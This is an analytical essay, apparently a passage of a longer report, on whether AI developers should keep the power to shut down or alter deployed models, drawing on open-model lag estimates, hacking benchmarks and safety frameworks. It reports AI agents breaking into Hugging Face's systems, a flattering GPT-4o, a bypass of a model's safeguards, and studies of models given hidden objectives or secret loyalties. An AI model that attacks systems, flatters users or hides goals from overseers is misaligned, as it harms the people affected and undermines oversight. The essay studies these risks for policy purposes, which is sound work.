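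Customers who switch may find that the new model has faults of its own, or the same fault if it is a fine-tuned version of the withdrawn model. But two models built separately are less likely to share a particular defect, and the developer can at least shut down the model it knows is defective.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A capable open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had been available for almost a month. That was no reason to leave OpenAI's agents running, because stopping them would still have ended the attack.

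Some harms fall in between. Most users of the sycophantic GPT-4o had not asked for flattery, so the rollback helped them, but users who wanted flattery could have looked for another model that flattered them.

### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

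That test is generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap grew to six months. Epoch AI warned that even six months could be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

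*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

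AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show how either model would perform against a well-protected company.

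Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Open models trail closed ones by almost twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on public ones, according to *How far behind are open models*, which draws on about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. The paper measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score on a benchmark and an open model passing it. The gap is probably longer on private tests because developers of open models train more heavily for the public ones. If so, the gap on real work could be larger still. Some of the private results may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can introduce faults.

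Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also estimated how far open models lag by fitting trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a reason to stress how close they are. Lyptus Research estimated the lag for hacking tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, gives the most recent estimate and covers Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

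| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
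| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures measure how old closed models were when the best open model matched them. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a new model needs to know how long open models will take to match that one, which could be very different. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

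### From months to substitutes

A gap in months also doesn't measure how good a substitute the open model is, which is the *e* in the calculation. CAISI's results on ExploitBench are a better measure. This test gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from it. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Mythos Preview 57. In the same month, CAISI and AISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish the weights. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for leading American models.

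These scores can't be read directly as values of *e*, because CAISI measured the American models' full ability by switching off the outer safeguards that the public versions have. In a separate check of ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 refused no requests. For an ordinary criminal, the open model may therefore be a closer substitute than it appears from the scores.

The value of an off switch also depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 against Mythos 5's 78. If those figures are right, withdrawing Mythos 5 would hardly affect someone searching for vulnerabilities but would hinder someone who needed a working attack.

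Lower prices make open models more attractive to attackers. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make around 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek, the weaker model, can sometimes complete the task.

Hardware requirements have the opposite effect. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI processors. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one server scored ten points below. Many people who want to misuse the strongest open models would have to rent access to them, and a hosting company can cut off that access.

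### What a few months can buy

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders with access to those models can look for weaknesses and fix them. Zhang notes that Anthropic gave selected partners this kind of access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

Defenders gain nothing from a lead if attackers can use the leading model too. The developer has to restrict who can use it, or at least block harmful uses, and be able to restore those limits when someone bypasses them. An off switch helps the developer restore them, even if an open model will catch up by the end of the year. For example, Anthropic used the Fable 5 suspension to add a filter against the bypass.

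A developer that delays withdrawing a model quickly loses the benefit of its lead over open models. In the invented example, suppose misuse of the model causes 100 units of harm each month and no useful substitute exists for the first four months after release. Withdrawing the model on the first day prevents 400 units of harm in those four months and 28 in each of the next eight. The total is 624 of the year's 1,200 units, or 52 per cent. Waiting two months cuts the share to 35 per cent, and waiting four cuts it to 19 per cent. In practice, misusers could use weaker models from the start, so the benefit of acting early would be somewhat smaller.

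Defenders also need time to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on the machines that need it. A company that runs its own website might do this in days. Hospitals had two months to install the update that would have stopped WannaCry, and many did not. A four-month lead may not help at all with an MRI scanner whose manufacturer rarely updates its software.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish corrections to its source code before ordinary users receive them in an update. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 some of these corrections, and it worked out how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases, needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A closed model's lead doesn't protect against this, because the open model doesn't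 have to discover the flaw. If defenders use their months of preparation to publish many more corrections, they will also give attackers many more clues they can use, unless users receive the updates sooner.

A lead of a few months is equally useless against dangers that take longer to fix. If an open model will soon help novices make a biological weapon, four months is too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, but it might be long enough for companies that sell synthetic DNA to improve how they screen orders.

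Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The AI-safety researcher Henry Papadatos says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computing power, so it could put a new model to work in the middle of an attack, which few hospitals could do with any model.

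### Safety frameworks and rivals' releases

Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI companies have published frameworks for handling severe risks. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, under which a company must apply certain safeguards if a model crosses a certain level of ability. Several companies have also addressed what happens if a competitor crosses the same level without comparable protection.

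OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

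A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another company created a serious risk by going ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the danger. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

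Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious level of danger only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If people could already achieve the same outcome with another company's model, Meta's model would not reach that level.

These provisions make some sense, because a company that keeps expensive safeguards after they stop making a difference loses customers to less careful rivals and may lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Without some flexibility, companies might also refuse to make any commitments.

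But the provisions do let developers cite one another to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose two companies have strict safeguards and a third publishes an equally capable open model. The first company relaxes its safeguards because of the third, and the second can then cite both. If each company adds only a little to the risk, each can claim that its own decision was harmless.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor should stop this race before developers drop all their safeguards. It works reasonably well if the competitor runs a hosted model with decent safeguards. But the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce any safeguards on it, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with almost any protection. The condition about overall risk would then be the only serious limit, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met it.

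The trigger may not be rare either. If open models continue to follow closed ones by four to ten months, a developer whose model crosses a dangerous threshold could expect an open model to cross it within a year, and a safeguard that the developer may drop at that point is temporary.

Developers could make these provisions much safer by limiting them to misuse. If an open model gives hackers the same help as a company's own model would, the company has some reason to relax the filters that block that help. But a competitor's release doesn't fix a model that malfunctions, so it gives the company no reason to give up its ability to stop one.

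## Whether developers should hold an off switch

Someone has to be able to stop a faulty model, but it doesn't have to be the developer. Toh and Jain want the most capable models to stay on controlled services whose operators can monitor, throttle, patch and retire them, under rules administered by public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish advanced models only if the developers provide credible evidence that they can manage the risks, because open weights have "no undo button".

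The case for developer control depends on four premises: serious faults may appear only after release, the developer is often best placed to diagnose them, one company can act faster than thousands of customers, and the developer will be willing to stop its own product.

### Would the developer notice, and would it act?

OpenAI's tests didn't catch GPT-4o's flattery, so some faults appear only after release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect organisations to catch most of the dangerous ones early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. In their example, if a robot sent out for paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

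They also cite research on a medical tool that doesn't fit this pattern. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted sepsis-prediction software from Epic, a medical-records company. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

The researchers found the problem by comparing Epic's alerts with what happened to patients. Customers and outside researchers will often notice a fault before the developer does, because they see the results. Amazon, for example, reported the bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

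Developers have a bigger advantage in finding the cause of a problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private, so a customer with the weights still lacks some of the best evidence. But a developer that can't see how people use its model, as with Claude Gov, may be the last to learn of a problem.

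The premise about speed is well supported. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, while many NHS trusts had not installed a vital Windows update after two months. Drupal, an open-source project whose software runs websites, can't update its users' sites for them. It published a fix for a severe flaw in October 2014, and two weeks later it told owners to assume that attackers had compromised any site not updated within seven hours of the fix's announcement.

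The weakest premise is that developers would be willing to use an off switch. OpenAI gave up little by reverting GPT-4o, but when it later decided to remove the model altogether, it soon reversed that decision because paying users complained.

Experience in other industries suggests that companies do withdraw profitable products, but late. In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which had brought in $2.5 billion the year before. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck had argued that the difference arose because the older drug protected the heart. An AI developer will often have similarly ambiguous evidence of harm and a similar financial reason to interpret it generously.

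### What the switch could do in the wrong hands

Toh and Jain's most tightly controlled tier includes AI for defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. A fault in these systems could do the most damage, but so could shutting them down. A developer can also benefit from the switch without using it, since a hospital that can't work without the model will find it hard to refuse a price rise.

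In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. People can agree with his decision and still doubt that a businessman should have been the one to make it.

A government can also control the switch by giving its holder orders, as the U.S. government did with Fable 5. Even without a valid order, it can apply pressure. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Trump administration barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. A developer facing that kind of threat might agree to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party.

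Intruders have hijacked remote controls of this kind. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, which cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

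Mistakes can spread just as widely. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. An accidental shutdown of a hosted model would be easier to reverse, but a hospital using the model would have to do without it until the developer restored it.

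Davidson and colleagues consider a worse danger, that someone could use AI to seize a country. They assume systems far more capable than today's, including some that could replace soldiers. A coup currently needs many people to cooperate or at least not interfere. When 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, nobody stopped them.

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a president hacks the army's AI systems, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. A president who controlled a supplier's off switch could disable systems without hacking them. The researchers still recommend that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch under human control, in case the weapons attempt a coup. They want it hard-coded, so that it doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Their reasoning supports having a switch, but not giving one person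 or company sole control of it.

### Should a company be able to overrule a government?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the Pentagon against Anthropic in court. AFPI's position, as O'Neill (2026) summarises it in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, is that private companies should not "dictate the terms of war". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the ability to withhold access, alter it or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if the company never intends sabotage.

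This is a strong argument against a switch that a supplier could use during an operation, because commanders can't replace a model mid-battle and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. It is weaker against a supplier that sets limits in advance or refuses to provide the next version, because the government can then use another supplier. MeriTalk reported that even the August ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

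The argument also assumes that the operations are lawful. Davidson and colleagues expect anyone attempting a coup to claim legal authority. In the past, soldiers and officials could refuse to take part, but AI systems may simply obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore want contracts to let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous deployments, which is close to what AFPI opposes.

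A company veto would be a poor substitute for soldiers' consciences, though. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to give models secret loyalties. A court or a legislative committee would be a better check on both sides, if it could act in time.

### Keeping control close to the user

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the parties that can control AI, from governments at the top through model developers, application developers and deploying organisations to individual users. They usually prefer control at the lowest possible level because central control creates single points of failure. When many products depend on one model, a single vulnerability exposes them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

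They mainly criticize *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. An off switch doesn't require such limits, because a developer can offer a hosted model to everyone and still shut it down. But a switch is a single point of failure, so part of their criticism applies. The Windows comparison supports both sides, since Windows's dominance helped the worms spread but also let one company write a fix for almost everybody.

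Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used. They concede that resilience needs many organisations to act and that governments have done far too little. Until that changes, giving up developers' switches would remove an existing defence while most of its replacement is still missing. In their earlier essay, they accept that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

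Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, makes a related case for open weights in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He thinks the law should place duties on each party for the decisions it controls: developers for testing and release, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate obligations. If an AI agent proposes deleting an article from a website, the site's software can require a person's approval, record the deletion and make it reversible.

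Letting product builders limit a model's permissions is probably better than a developer's off switch for preventing harm that the model does through other software, because the builder can block one action and leave everything else running. But permissions don't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a wrong drug dose.

Buytaert would let a government block publication of a model's weights if the model made mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. He wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous but thought it was only a matter of time.

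### Stopping a model and secretly changing it

Thayer lists withholding a model and altering it as parts of the same threat, but a developer can give up one power and keep the other. Customers notice a shutdown at once and can switch to a backup, complain or sue, whereas a secretly altered model may mislead its users for years.

To rule out secret changes after delivery, the developer can calculate a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and store it in several safe places. The customer tests that version and then accepts only weights that match. The only remote power the developer keeps could be letting the model's permission expire, using a lease or the key-release technology described earlier.

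The fingerprint also has to cover the system prompt, the filters and the software that runs the model. A check of the weights alone would have missed OpenAI's first correction to GPT-4o, which changed only the prompt.

A fingerprint can't show whether the model was trustworthy to begin with. Davidson and colleagues worry that a company's leaders could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve the customer. They suggest dividing development between separate teams, having several people review all the code, and giving outside auditors access to the training data. They admit detection could still fail if a company becomes much more capable than its auditors.

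If a developer gives up secret changes and the customer has to approve every correction, the developer may have to choose between waiting for approval and stopping the whole model. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 would have been such a correction. The developer could instead make urgent changes immediately, show the customer exactly what it had changed, and let the customer reverse it. That would work for a hospital that wants accurate answers, but a fraudster would undo the change, so the developer would still need the power to cut off that customer.

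### Arrangements between the extremes

Developers can guard against misuse of an off switch by requiring several people to agree before anyone uses it. The table gives an invented example with five independent keyholders, each with a 2 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Keyholders who must agree to a shutdown | Chance that an attacker can force one in a year | Chance that a justified one fails |
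|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree to a shutdown looks like a good compromise, but only if the keyholders are independent. If three of them live in the same country, one government can probably compel all three. Agreement also takes time, and honest keyholders may disagree about the evidence.

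An off switch can also work by stopping a model unless it regularly receives permission to keep running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a switch of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week, so any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Each signature would cover all the chips or none, which would prevent anyone from using the system to stop only an enemy's chips, but would also mean that a mistaken shutdown affected the whole world.

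No AI company appears to have given outsiders a share in its shutdown decisions, but ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, has used shared control since 2010 for the master key that protects them. At each of two sites, at least three of seven volunteers from around the world normally have to attend before anyone can use the key. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these ceremonies by four days, which did no harm because the existing signatures were still valid. If AI chips needed a new permission every week, there would be much less time to fix a problem like this.

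Another approach is to let the customer hold the switch but legally require the customer to use it. This protects the customer from the supplier's demands and from anyone who might steal a switch held by the supplier. However, the customer may still delay, as NHS trusts did with the Windows update.

Aviation shows that such a duty can work. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Alaska grounded its own MAX 9s within hours, and the next day the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to ground about 171 aircraft until they had inspected them. Boeing didn't need a remote switch, but the regulator had a register of every aircraft and could punish an airline that disobeyed. Most AI customers face nothing comparable. Under a duty of this kind in the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must suspend use if they have reason to think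 a system presents a serious risk.

It seems better for an army to hold the switch itself, under such a duty, than for the developer to hold it. The developer would then be unable to interrupt a battle, but an inspector independent of the commanders would have to check that the army complied with the duty.

To address secrecy, a developer could record every shutdown, software change and government order in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Customers could then see whether the developer treated them differently from others. Apple does part of this for the servers that handle some Apple Intelligence requests. It publishes a record of the approved server software, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything else. A log can't prevent a wrongful shutdown, and a military customer would object to making the log public. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving sensitive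 information to trusted bodies, including legislators from all the major parties, and publishing redacted versions.

Courts and regulators can compel a developer to stop running a profitable model even when it doesn't want to. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Because OpenAI ran the model itself, it could comply by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and controls.

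Official orders don't protect customers from a government that misuses its power, and officials issued the Fable 5 order without a judge's approval. A law could allow an emergency shutdown for a few days and require a court's permission to extend it. The government would then have to produce its evidence quickly, but even a shutdown of a few days could be decisive in a war or an election.

Fallback systems reduce the damage from almost every kind of shutdown, whether it comes from a threat, a theft or a mistake, but they don't help when a customer misuses a model.

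A backup from another supplier can also share the original's weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues warn that buying military AI from several companies gives little protection if they all used the same developer's AI to build it. Many customers fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 during the Fable 5 suspension, but that model also came from Anthropic, so it would not have helped if the order had covered the whole company.
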